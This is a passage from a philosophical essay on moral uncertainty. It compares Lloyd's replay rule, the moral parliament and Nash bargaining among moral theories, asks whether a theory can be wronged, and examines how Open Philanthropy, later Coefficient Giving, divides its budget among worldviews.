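The donor should therefore buy 55.04 units of I and 44.96 of J. Otherwise T1 would benefit from her earlier ignorance. Lloyd objects to the "dead hand" of past evidence as well as that of past credences. If an agent has handed over resources in return for a later payment, and the donor has since lost most of her confidence in that agent's theory, Lloyd thinks the agent's right to the payment should shrink.

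His rule covers both kinds of change. To decide what to do now, the donor models every choice she has faced in her life, up to and including the present one, on these terms:

1. In each of those choices, the agents receive shares of the resources she had at the time, in proportion to the credences she has today.
2. The agents have the empirical evidence that is available today.
3. They may spend, trade and sign contracts as before, including contracts about later choices.
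4. They believe that any contracts about choices still in the donor's future will be strictly enforced.

The donor should do whatever the agents do in the present choice when this replayed history reaches equilibrium. That is, she should do what would now be right if she had always had her current credences and evidence.

*Priorities* can show what happens when credences change. Suppose that the donor buys 100 units of D, as the agents agreed, and her credence in T2 then falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If she kept to the contract, she would spend all of the later 100 units on F. If she ignored the contract and divided the later units by her present credences, she would spend only 20 on F. In the replay, T2's agent owns 20 units in each round. Without a contract, the theories would now score 1,020 and 480, and Position Maximin leads to a deal in which D still gets all of the first 100 units but F gets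 only 66.25 of the later ones. This deal gives T2's agent something in return for the 20 units she gives up in the first round of the replay, but the donor actually used 50 units of T2's share to buy D.

### What the theory-agents own

Ruth and Omar could make the same bargain. Each has 50 units this year and will have 50 next year, and Omar gives this year's units to Ruth's cause in return for her support next year. If everyone then loses faith in Omar's cause, Ruth still owes him 50 units. Nobody could reduce the debt by announcing that, given current opinion, Omar had only ever owned 20. But the donor reduces the present claim of T2's agent in this way, because the replay changes what she owned in the past.

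The agents' property is secure only within a single run of the model. Lloyd notes that each model goes out of date when the choice it was built for does, and that the donor builds a new one for her next choice. So the agents sign contracts they believe will be enforced, and the donor later replaces those contracts with others, which would be fraud if done to people.

A theory's share does resemble Ruth's in one way, though, since neither shrinks just because a rival has more at stake. Omar does not acquire Ruth's units by caring about his cause a hundred times as much as she cares about hers. Lloyd considers a donor who moves her credence from a theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times more. Under expected choiceworthiness, this could change most of what she does, but in Lloyd's model it changes nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a donor who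 is almost certain that she should buy bed nets, but has a tiny credence in a religion on which the same money could save a soul from eternal damnation. The religion's agent gets a tiny endowment, however much the agent thinks is at stake. The other theories' agents keep their shares for as long as the donor keeps her credences.

The "dead hand" argument seems right about credences. When the donor loses her reason for an agent's endowment, she also loses her reason to honour any contract that rests on it. The argument is less convincing about evidence. In *Risk*, T1's agent gave up something in the first round for a promise about an uncertain event. She loses 50 on her own scale if the windfall never comes, and if it does come, she gets the terms that would have suited a certainty. At the original odds, a contract for 55.04 units would have been worth −32.86 to her, against 0 for no contract,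 so she would not have signed it. A householder would likewise refuse fire insurance from a company that recalculated every payout as if both sides had always known about the fire.

The agent cannot complain, because she does not exist. But it is unclear what justified the donor's purchase of 100 units of H in the first round, since the donor relied on a promise that her own rule would not let her keep.

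### Savers and spenders

On the EA Forum, a commenter on Lloyd's paper objects that the replay rule is unfair to theory-agents who save. If shares always follow present credences, an agent who has invested her units must split the proceeds with agents who have spent theirs. The agents more interested in saving will therefore keep subsidising the rest.

Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.5 in each of T1 and T2 and a fund of 100 units. T1's agent spends her 50 at once. T2's agent invests her 50 and doubles it, so the donor has 100 units again. The donor's credences have not changed. If she divides the 100 equally, T2's agent has gained nothing by waiting. The unfairness is only figurative, but the donor could still get bad advice. An agent who expected to lose half of her savings would spend early, and the donor would then spend early too, even if waiting was much better according to T2 and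 no worse according to T1. The agents could agree to save together, as the commenter points out, but they would not all be equally keen.

Lloyd's wording permits this equal division, because the agents receive shares of the donor's resources in each choice, and her resources include money in the bank. But the rule also requires her to replay her whole history, and in the replay T2's agent again invests 50 units and ends up with 100. To divide the savings again, the donor would have to confiscate what that agent made with its own property or count the same money twice. In Kathleen's case, too, the agents keep what they earn with their shares of her working hours. It seems better to read the rule as dividing only what comes in from outside. On that reading, savers do not subsidise anyone while credences stay the same.

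Problems arise when the donor's credences change. Suppose that her credence in T2 falls to 0.2 after the investment has doubled. In the replay, T2's agent starts with 20 units and turns them into 40, while T1's agent spends 80 in the first round. This deals with another of the commenter's worries, that a discredited theory should lose its gains as well as its initial endowment. But the donor has 100 units in the bank, and the model accounts for only 40 of them. If her credence in T2 had risen to 0.8 instead, T2's agent would own 160 units, which is 60 more than the donor has. *Priorities* avoids this problem because the donor has to spend each 100 units as soon as she gets them. A donor who can save needs a further rule for handling the surplus or shortfall.

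The commenter's alternatives adjust what each agent actually holds. Suppose the credences in T1, T2 and T3 are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and their agents hold 60, 20 and 20 units after some saving and spending. The credences then change to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

One method is to multiply each holding by the factor by which its theory's credence has changed, and then scale the results to add up to 100. This gives 75, 8.3 and 16.7. T3's agent has lost units even though the donor's credence in T3 hasn't changed. The method also goes wrong for agents in debt, because a rise in credence would increase their debt.

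Another method adds or subtracts the change in credence in percentage points. The holdings become 80, 0 and 20. T3's agent is safe, but T2's agent has nothing left, even though the donor still has a credence of 0.2 in T2. If T2's agent had started with only 10 units, she would now owe 10.

The commenter also considers letting the agents vote on a rule in advance. The agents of popular theories might then write the rule to suit themselves, unless they all voted without knowing their credences or holdings. Finally, the commenter suggests changing the additive method so that no agent falls below zero, and averaging it with some version of the multiplying one. With the versions above, this gives 77.5, 4.2 and 18.3, and T3's agent still loses a little for no reason.

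At a minimum, the commenter wants agents to lose units only when their theories lose credence, and to lose nearly all their units only when their theories lose nearly all their credence. A fall in credence should not let an agent pass her debts on to others. If nobody is in debt, a simple rule meets these conditions. When a theory loses some fraction of its credence, its agent forfeits the same fraction of her units, and the agents whose theories have gained credence divide the forfeited units. In the example, T2 has lost half of its credence, so its agent forfeits 10 units and the holdings become 70, 10 and 20.

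But suppose the donor then returns to her original credences. T1's agent forfeits a third of her 70 units to T2's agent, who started with 20 units and now has about 33. The donor has the same opinions as before, but her wavering has moved 13 units. The replay rule avoids this because it depends only on her present credences, not on how she arrived at them.

### The 2025 version

In their 2025 article, Kaczmarek and colleagues rename the model Moral Marketplace Theory and keep its central parts. The agents still receive resources in proportion to credence, spend them as they like, and make a deal only when it benefits them. If they cannot agree, each spends her own share. The article replaces Position Maximin with the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the agents' gains. This requires a numerical scale for each theory, and for simplicity the article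 covers only theories that have one.

With credences of 0.5, as above, the two solutions agree in *Priorities* and *Risk*, but they can differ when credences are unequal. In the version of *Priorities* where credence in T2 has fallen to 0.2, an even swap would give the agents gains of 80 and 620, whose product is 49,600. The deal that Position Maximin selects, with 66.25 units for F, gives gains of 113.75 and 350, whose product is only about 39,800. So a donor who combined the replay rule with Nash bargaining would still spend all of the later 100 units on F. In this case, losing more than half of her credence in T2 would not diminish the rights of T2's agent, contrary to what Lloyd thought most plausible.

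The article also reconsiders choices that the donor cannot divide. In the 2022 paper, each agent gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals her theory's credence, and the winner decides. A person with 10 percent credence in a theory that favours pushing a man in front of a trolley would then have a 10 percent chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second option, in which the agents bargain as if a lottery will follow, but the decision maker then does whatever was most likely to win. The 10 percent theory's ticket would then have some value in bargaining but could never win.

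Lloyd let the agents make contracts about any choice in the donor's life, but the later article limits them to bargaining over plans that she is capable of deciding on now, an approach it calls *decisionism*. Someone who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also where to give $1 million, can easily decide on both at once, so the agents may trade one decision for the other. But hardly anyone can decide now on everything she will do for the rest of her life.

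The article contains no replay rule and does not discuss credences that change, so it offers no guidance to a donor who reaches the later round of *Priorities* with a credence of 0.2 in T2. If she applied decisionism afresh, she would decide only how to spend the second 100 units. T2's agent would then have 20 units to spend on F and would get no compensation for the 50 that went to D.

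## The moral parliament and whether a theory can be wronged

Lloyd's imaginary agents own property, whereas an older proposal gives such agents votes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally unsure person should act as if her theories had sent delegates to a parliament, and he developed the idea with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) contains the first formal statement of it. Seats are in some ways a better comparison for a theory's share than property, since nobody expects a party to keep its seats for ever.

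### Delegates, bargaining and a vote

Each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, so the health and climate donor would have 60 delegates for one theory and 40 for the other. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes across motions or propose new compromises. Then each casts one vote on each motion. Newberry and Ord favour *proportional chances voting*, in which a lottery picks the winner and an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with small groups, because any vote might decide the outcome.

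Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 0.3 in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 0.1 in one that counts all animals, and 0.2 in an absolute ban on eating pork. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her most probable theory favours the pie, while the linguine has the best chance of being permissible, at 50 percent. Newberry and Ord think that her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is less obvious than they suggest, because the curry is the worst of the three dishes on the human-only theory, and that theory's 40 delegates would be giving up a 40 percent chance of pie. They would presumably want something in return on another motion.

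Newberry and Ord largely set aside the question of when to hold "moral elections" and treat the parliament's seats as already filled whenever a decision comes up. They also leave open when a person should repeal an earlier decision, so they do not explain what happens to a bargain if the seats change before the delegates have carried it out.

### What each side gets if talks fail

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, do without the vote and rely on bargaining alone. They use a version of the Nash solution that takes account of credences. With two theories, the decision-maker chooses the option that maximises

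(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂,

where *u*₁ is the option's value on the first theory, *p*₁ is her credence in that theory, and *d*₁ is the value, on that theory, of the *disagreement point*. This is whatever happens if the parties fail to agree. Neither side will accept less than it would get there, and a side with little to lose from a breakdown can hold out for more.

When people bargain, the disagreement point (what happens if they fail to agree) is usually a matter of fact. If Ruth and Omar cannot agree on a joint project, each keeps their own money. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe bargaining between theories as "only metaphorical", and see no obvious fact about what would happen if it failed. The decision-maker has to pick a disagreement point that leads to sensible advice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several, including the worst available result for each theory,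 a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals the decision-maker's credence in it, and doing nothing.

The choice matters even in a simple case. Suppose again that, on each theory, a unit is worth 5 if it goes to the favoured cause, 1 if it goes to the other, and nothing if it is unspent. If *h* of the donor's 100 units go to health and the rest go to the other cause, the plan is worth 100 + 4*h* on the theory that favours health and 500 − 4*h* on the other.

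| Disagreement point | Units for health at credences 0.6 / 0.4 | Units for health at credences 0.3 / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst available result for each theory | 60 | 30 |
| Lottery weighted by credence | 60 | 30 |
| Nothing spent | 65 | 20 |
| Last year's 60/40 budget | 60 | 60 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not propose last year's budget as the fallback, but their formula allows it. Any change to that budget would then leave one side worse off than no deal, so the delegates would never agree to change it, however much the donor's credences shifted. The formula can therefore make a theory's share as rigid as Ruth's. But the donor has no reason to let her delegates fall back on last year's budget, whereas Ruth can fall back on her 60 units because they belong to her.

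### Minorities and fair competition

Newberry and Ord recommend their voting rule partly because it resists the "tyranny of the majority". Under an ordinary vote, a theory with 51 seats would decide everything. The lottery gives every minority a chance, but it could also select an option that almost all the delegates reject. They therefore suggest a sham lottery, as in the 2025 version of Lloyd's model, in which the delegates expect a random draw but the option with the most votes wins. Real members of parliament would eventually notice, but Newberry and Ord write that in the imaginary case "we are free to stipulate their ignorance".

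If the delegates had claims, deceiving them in this way would be fraud, because a minority would have made concessions for a chance of winning that it never had. Newberry and Ord can accept the deception because the minority's protection is meant to produce good compromises, and imaginary delegates who are wrong about the rules can reach those just as well.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart used the language of fairness more directly. He proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every theory, and defended this as a principle of "fair competition among moral theories", comparable to counting every voter equally however strongly she feels. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a person can be treated unfairly, but "one cannot be unfair to a theory". They still want theories to have "equal say" when nothing shows how the stakes compare across theories.

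Their example is a choice between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which divides the sum by the number of people. If the two scales were set to match in a world with one person, total utilitarianism would settle almost every real decision about population, because the real world has billions of people. If they matched at 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average utilitarianism would settle almost all of them. Either way, an arbitrary choice of scale would determine the decision, when the decision-maker's credences should. "Equal say" protects her from that kind of bias, and the argument does not assume that a theory can mind losing.

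The same account requires that a rise in credence should never make the outcome worse by the standards of the theory that gained. Some respected voting methods fail this test. In one case, a military commander called Jane has credences in five theories, and one such method selects arming her soldiers heavily. She then hears new arguments for one of the theories and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects bombing an ammunition factory, which that theory ranks below arming the soldiers. Jane has received bad advice, since evidence for a theory has moved her away from what it recommends, but she has not wronged the theory.

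### What it takes to be wronged

Philosophers disagree about what makes a duty owed to someone, and a theory might do better on one account than on another.

On the *interest account*, a right protects some aspect of the right-holder's own good. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, considers the Taj Mahal. Its custodians have duties to look after it, but for the sake of a nation's pride or of people who love art. The building has no wishes, aims or natural growth, and a mere thing "has no good of its own". Feinberg concludes that only beings with interests can have rights, because only they can benefit or be represented. A trustee can, for example, act for a dog that has inherited money. On this view, a delegate can state what follows from utilitarianism but cannot strictly represent it, because the theory has no interests and gains nothing if she wins the vote.

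Raz (1988) defines rights more exactly in *The Nature of Rights*. Someone has a right when an aspect of her wellbeing is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason to hold another person to be under a duty. Only a being whose wellbeing is valuable in itself, or an "artificial person" such as a corporation, can have rights. If you promise a neighbour to water her plants, your duty benefits the plants, but you owe it to the neighbour.

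The clause about artificial persons looks more promising for theories, because believers can found a church or a society. Such a body can own land and sue, and it keeps its land when outsiders stop believing its doctrine. But it holds the land through deeds and gifts, and it would keep its rights even if its members changed their doctrine completely. Feinberg thinks the interests of corporate bodies are ultimately those of the people in them. The donor's 60 health delegates have no charter, officers or members, and she can dismiss them by changing her mind.

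The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a *will account*, on which the holder of a right is the person who controls someone else's duty. If Omar owes Ruth 30 units, she may insist on payment, sue him or waive the debt. This account is stricter than Feinberg's, and its critics object that it leaves babies without rights, since a baby cannot waive anything. Theories have no rights on this account for the same reason. The donor could imagine a delegate who insists on 60 units, but she would also decide when the delegate relents, and a debtor who can cancel her own debt at will is not bound by it.

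T. M. Scanlon proposes a general test of wrongness, under which an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Only objections that individuals could raise on their own behalf count, so a utilitarian may not object that a principle lowers total wellbeing, but someone whom the principle leaves in pain may object to the pain.

Patients at a malaria clinic could object to a principle that allows donors to recalculate their budgets whenever their credences change, because sudden cuts would leave them with half-finished treatment. People whom climate work would protect could object to a principle that holds donors to their first division forever. A principle that permits changes after fair notice might survive both objections. Under it, the clinic could have a complaint about an overnight cut even if the donor had promised it nothing, so its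 protection would extend beyond the promise discussed earlier. But the patients' objection is about their own treatment, and nobody in the argument objects on behalf of the theory.

A party that loses half its seats because people stopped voting for it has no complaint, but if its opponents expelled half its members for holding implausible views, the people who had elected them would have a serious one. In the moral parliament, the donor is the entire electorate and a change in her credences is equivalent to an election, so a theory that loses seats because of such a change has no complaint.

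### Adherents, extremists and the theory that might be true

People can wrong a theory's adherents. Suppose that Leila has spent years studying whether insects suffer, and the donor promises to read her work before setting next year's credences. The donor then drops the theory without reading the work because she dislikes Leila's religion. She has broken a promise and treated Leila with contempt, and she owes her an apology and a proper reading, but not any seats. If the donor reads everything carefully and remains unconvinced, Leila may be disappointed, but she has received what she was due. If Leila had paid into the fund herself, however, she would own a share of it, whatever anyone thought about insects.

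Another defence of protected shares is that they stop extreme theories from dominating a person's decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She reads that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. Her credence in insect sentience is very small, but not small enough to offset such numbers. She therefore devotes nearly all her time and money to insects, though she remains almost certain that this is worthless. In a parliament, as in Lloyd's model, the insects' delegates would have very little power, however much they believed was at stake.

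This is a good reason for a rule, though bargaining does not always provide the protection. Suppose two options are worth 1,000 and 999 on a theory with a credence of 0.99, and 0 and 10 on a theory with a credence of 0.01. If a breakdown in the talks is worth 0 on both theories, the Nash formula selects the second option outright. The majority's delegates have so much to lose from a breakdown that they concede completely. The rule exists for the sake of Heiyau and those her money could help, so she may replace it when she finds a better safeguard, without asking the delegates of the moderate theories for permission.

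The most serious defence of the idea that a theory can be wronged is that the neglected theory may be correct. Suppose that pigs have rights and Kira orders the pork pie. Then she has helped to wrong a pig, even though most of her credence was in theories on which pigs have no such rights. But the pig's complaint would be just as strong if the theory that pigs have rights had never had a seat in her parliament. And neglecting a true theory does not always wrong someone. If beautiful buildings matter even when nobody sees them, a donor who lets the ruined temple collapse has allowed a loss without wronging anyone.

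Kira should worry about the pig in proportion to how likely it is that pigs have rights and how badly she would be wronging it if they do. This gives her a reason to take theories with few seats into account, and to reallocate the seats as her evidence changes, because when a theory becomes less probable, the victims it identifies are less likely to be real.

### Entitlement as one delegate among others

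The argument so far has assumed that people have standing entitlements, which is itself a moral view that a reasonable person may be unsure of. Suppose Omar has a credence of 0.8 in the view that Ruth's units are hers, and 0.2 in a utilitarianism on which he should move 30 of them to climate work. If he hedges proportionally, he takes 6. If his credence in her entitlement later drops to 0.5, he takes another 9. Ruth's share would then change with Omar's credences, just as the health theory's share changes with the donor's.

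Omar might reply that a parliament may divide only what belongs to the person who convenes it, so his may not divide Ruth's units. But he has access to them because he knows the password to their joint account, and his utilitarian delegates will ask why they may not vote on how to use them. If he answers that the money is Ruth's, he is assuming the view in dispute. Someone who already accepts entitlements can give this answer in good faith, but it gives no reason to a person who doubts them.

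Another possibility is to give entitlement one delegate among others and trust that delegate to bargain hard. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt offer a test case. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, killing is slightly better than letting two die, but where the money goes matters far more. Under common-sense morality, avoiding the killing matters far more than the money. If the theories' delegates bargain over each choice separately, she should toss a coin to decide whether to kill. If they bargain over both together, with suitable numbers, they agree that she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk.

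With the values that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assign, this protection holds until Jenny's credence in common-sense morality falls below 5 percent. At 2 percent, the formula gives a 60 percent chance that she should kill. The potential victim is also safe only because there was a million dollars to trade. A person with a right not to be killed would have it even if Jenny had no money to give away, so bargaining can have the same effect as a right in many cases, but it doesn't provide one.

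Raz suggests a more reassuring answer when he describes rights as intermediate conclusions that people with different ultimate values can share. A follower of Nozick, a follower of Rawls and a utilitarian who worries about insecurity might all conclude that Omar should leave Ruth's units alone. Her title would then have far more votes than any one of the theories supporting it. This probably explains why property is fairly secure among people who disagree about ethics. But the coalition could break up over a secret transfer that did a great deal of good, and it would be weaker still in a dispute over who should receive what when nobody yet held anything.

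The objection also applies to the parliament itself. If every uncertain moral view is only one delegate, then so is the view that theories should have seats in proportion to credence. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, counts this higher-level uncertainty among the most serious worries about the approach. Omar would need a second parliament to choose the rules of the first, and a third to choose those of the second. He has to stop somewhere and act on a rule without a vote. That weakens the assumption that entitlement must be put to a vote, but it does not show that entitlement is the right place to stop.

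A better reply separates Ruth's claim from Omar's confidence in it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish what a person should do according to the true moral view from what is appropriate for her to do given her credences. If Ruth has a claim, she has it whether Omar's credence is 0.8 or 0.5. His doubts may make him less blameworthy for taking her money, but they do not weaken her claim to it. The health theory, by contrast, has its 60 seats only because of the donor's credence.

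This suggests that splitting the difference is a poor way to handle doubts about somebody else's property, though it does not tell Omar how to act while he is unsure and has only his credences to go on. Giving 60 units to a good cause may do 60 percent as much good as giving 100, but taking 6 units from Ruth instead of 30 does not respect her title by 80 percent, because if she has the title, Omar has still stolen 6 units.

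The difference is clearest if he later becomes convinced he was wrong. He must then return the 6 units to Ruth and apologise for taking them. When the donor regains her confidence in the health theory, she draws up a new budget, but she owes the health delegates no compensation for the period when their share was smaller.

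## A foundation that divides its budget among worldviews

Open Philanthropy has faced the donor's problem in practice. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016 it adopted *worldview diversification*, the policy of putting significant resources behind every worldview it finds highly plausible. It defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs may concern facts and methods as well as morality, so a worldview is broader than a moral theory. One person might fund work on pandemics because she thinks future generations matter enormously, and another because she expects a terrible pandemic within ten years. A worldview's share of the budget can therefore change because of ordinary news, even if nobody has changed their mind about ethics.

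### Reasons for spreading the money

The case against dividing a budget among worldviews is that two causes are very unlikely to do equal good per dollar, so a funder might as well make its best guess and put everything there. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, estimated that its top malaria charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy's own rough estimate in 2016 was that campaigns against battery cages could produce the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. On these estimates, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if the two kinds of year matter equally, and none if hens do not matter at all.

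One reply is that returns diminish. Open Philanthropy guessed that in some fields, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a first instalment does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the others. Ten instalments spread across all ten worldviews do 5 + 9 = 14 units, while ten instalments for the best one do only 10, twice what the first did. This argument does not apply to small donors, and Open Philanthropy did not recommend the policy even to someone giving $100,000 a year. It also listed practical benefits of dividing the budget, such as being useful to donors with different views and keeping staff morale up when one field makes little progress.

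That calculation assumes that every worldview's achievements can be measured in the same units. Open Philanthropy doubted this in a January 2018 update. Suppose it is evenly split between a view on which a hen's life matters 1 percent as much as a human life and a view on which hens do not matter. If it sets the value of a human life at 1, a hen's life is worth 0.01 or 0, which averages 0.005, so one human counts for 200 hens. If it instead sets the value of a hen's life at 1, a human life is worth 100 on the first view and some astronomical number, say a billion, on the second, so one human counts for about 500 million hens. The credences are the same both times, but the first calculation gives hens far more weight relative to humans. Open Philanthropy saw no clear principle for choosing between the two.

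### Deals that nobody made

The 2018 plan was to divide the capital into "buckets", each with its own worldview and standard for judging grants. The size of a bucket would depend partly on how likely the foundation thought it was to endorse that worldview after long reflection. The foundation would also give somewhat more to worldviews on which more was at stake, and adjust the shares to reflect what it called *fairness agreements*.

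To apply a fairness agreement, the foundation imagines an agent for each worldview, asks what deal the agents would have made before anyone knew certain facts, and acts on that deal. Suppose a long-term agent and a near-term agent each have 50 units, and the risk that civilisation will collapse is equally likely to turn out high or low. The long-term agent values a unit at 3 if the risk is high and at 1 if it is low. The near-term agent values a unit at 2 in either case. They might agree to give the long-term agent 70 of the 100 units if the risk is high and 25 if it is low. This deal raises the long-term agent's expected score from 100 to 117.5 and the near-term agent's from 100 to 105.

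If the foundation then learns that the risk is high, it gives the long-term bucket 70 units, although it is still only 50 percent confident in the worldview behind it. Lloyd's replay rule would leave the split at 50/50, because a near-term agent with today's evidence would have no reason to give up 20 units. Fairness agreements are better at directing money to unusually good opportunities. But they are also easy to manipulate, since the foundation has to guess what it would have expected before investigating, and a funder who wants to move money can usually conclude that the opportunities are surprisingly good. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was unsure how to identify such agreements in practice.

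It nevertheless expected long-term causes to benefit from them, because it thought that advanced AI made the present an unusual time and few other philanthropists were funding such work. It expected to recommend at least half of its capital for these causes. About another 10 percent would go to "straightforward charity", which at the time meant programmes recommended by GiveWell. If the worldviews together allocated less than that, the foundation would probably make up the difference. Open Philanthropy thought its board members would probably agree that they would be far more nervous about self-deception without this money, especially since many of its focus areas were now quite ambitious. So the 10 percent would remain if credence fell, as Ruth's 60 units do, but it was there partly to protect the funders from their own mistakes.

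### How the budget has moved

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *Worldview Diversification*, rewritten from the 2016 statement, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. The foundation divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one overall, without a precise formula, and expects its views to keep changing. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it tries to use common units within each area but, for the largest philosophical questions, divides the budget by the weight it puts on each worldview.

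The foundation's support for GiveWell's recommendations has gone up and down several times.

| Announced | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $300 million for 2021, up from $100 million in 2020, with a tentative plan for $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023 |
| July 2022 | $350 million for 2022 |
| October 2023 | $300 million for three years |
| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026, replacing the $175 million |
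| November 2026 | $3.5 billion more for 2027 and 2028 |

Most of these changes had little to do with moral credences. The 2022 figure fell short of the plan because a stock market decline had reduced the available assets, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, though Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, still announced an increase on the year before. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that Good Ventures' assets had risen by about half since the end of 2023, and that a new way of converting GiveWell's estimates into the foundation's own units made GiveWell's programmes look 44 percent better. By July, the foundation expected much more money from Good Ventures and other funders in later years, and wanted to spend some of it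 early while lives were cheaper to save, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It also thought that AI might make the world so much richer that health programmes would need less charity. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, adds that Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give faster.

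The reason for the 2023 cut is less clear. The foundation attributes the higher standard it applied that year to declining assets, better opportunities elsewhere and "shifting allocations in our portfolio", the last of which may reflect a change in the worldviews' weights. Even its leaders disagree about how much the weights matter here. Berger thinks the GiveWell grants have some extra value as a form of worldview diversification, while his colleague Otis Reid thinks cost-effectiveness comparisons already cover whatever value they have.

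Funding for catastrophic risks has also changed. According to *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, at some point after 2018 the foundation assumed in its planning that long-term causes would end up with 30 to 50 percent of its funding, though it thought they might still get more. Its spending on technical AI safety then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes this increase to more capable AI systems, which had made safety experiments more useful, so that money and talent were now the main constraints.

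A transfer in October 2026 is harder to reconcile with the idea that each worldview owns its bucket. The foundation, Coefficient Giving, sometimes invests in companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the charity would receive any shares acquired this way. If the catastrophic-risk worldview owned its bucket, as in Lloyd's model, its agent would object that the profits on her investments were paying for bed nets. Coefficient Giving had no such agent to consult, and it gives the shares away so that its work on AI policy is credibly independent of the companies.

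### Fixed yearly sums

If a foundation gives each cause a fixed sum every year, some other allocation might do better by every cause. Suppose the foundation gives $50 million to health and $50 million to hens in each of two years. The table shows the effect of giving $1 million more or less.

| | Health | Hens |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 400 years of healthy life | 100,000 hens out of cages |
| Year two | 200 years of healthy life | 200,000 hens out of cages |

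If the foundation accepts the split in year one, it treats a year of healthy life as equal to freeing 250 hens. In year two, the same split equates a healthy year with freeing 1,000 hens, though the foundation's beliefs about hens haven't changed. If it had moved $1 million from hens to health in year one and $1 million back in year two, it would have gained 200 more years of healthy life and freed 100,000 more hens.

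The foundation could remove the inconsistency without comparing hens with humans. It could save $1 million of the hen bucket's money from year one to spend in year two, and borrow $1 million against the health bucket's year-two money to spend in year one. The result would be exactly the same as using one exchange rate between hens and humans every year, which requires the common unit that the foundation says it lacks. The mistake was to fix the sum for each *year*, and a foundation with a single worldview could make it too. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan was more flexible, since each bucket would have its own standard for deciding whether to spend its money now or save it.

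But borrowing is risky. Suppose the people in charge of the AI bucket become more alarmed every year, and every year they borrow from the hen bucket, promising to repay when things calm down. The separate hen bucket was partly meant to limit the damage if their alarm was mistaken. Its managers give up that protection if they accept the borrowers' own estimate of the emergency when deciding whether to lend.

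### Bargains and who would enforce them

The agents of two worldviews can also bargain without debt. In a *compromise*, they pool their money for a project that is neither one's favourite. If they contribute equally and returns do not diminish, the project has to be at least half as good as each agent's favourite by her own standards. Preventing pandemics might pass this test for both a health agent and a catastrophic-risk agent. In a *trade*, each avoids something the other dislikes. People tend to eat more meat as they escape poverty, so a health agent might avoid the projects most likely to expand factory farming, and in return an animal agent might avoid campaigns that make food more expensive for the poor. Either agent can stop cooperating as soon as the other does, so these bargains need little enforcement.

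*Wagers* and *loans* are riskier because one side pays first. A catastrophic-risk agent might take $10 million from the health bucket now and promise $30 million in ten years if AI has stalled by then. But if AI has stalled, the foundation will probably have lost confidence in her worldview and cut her budget, so she may be unable to pay. Even if she has the money, she may think averting a new threat of war matters more than paying the debt. A loan can leave the lender worse off even if the borrower repays it. If the borrowed money funds work that impresses the foundation enough to raise its credence in the borrower's worldview, the health bucket could get its $10 million back and then lose more than that in the next budget.

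Agents may also keep their bargains because they have a *common cause*. If a scandal in one field would discourage donors to the others, each agent has a reason to help and restrain the rest, and a threat to leave the group can have some influence. This mechanism might work among separate charities that share a reputation, but a bucket cannot leave the foundation.

Within one foundation, the people who control the money have to enforce the bargains between buckets. In 2018 the funders of Good Ventures had the final say over the buckets. They could make the AI bucket repay the hen bucket, or they could simply cancel the debt. When one independent charity lends money to another, the lender's directors can go to court, but nobody could sue on behalf of the hen bucket because the same people would be creditor and debtor.

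### What the foundation owes to people

The foundation does owe things to its grantees, staff and partners. A charity with a signed award can demand the money, and an employee can demand her salary and notice period. Other claims are weaker and depend on what people had reason to expect. Open Philanthropy recognised some of these in 2018, when it wrote of fulfilling "implicit commitments" to grantees and potential grantees.

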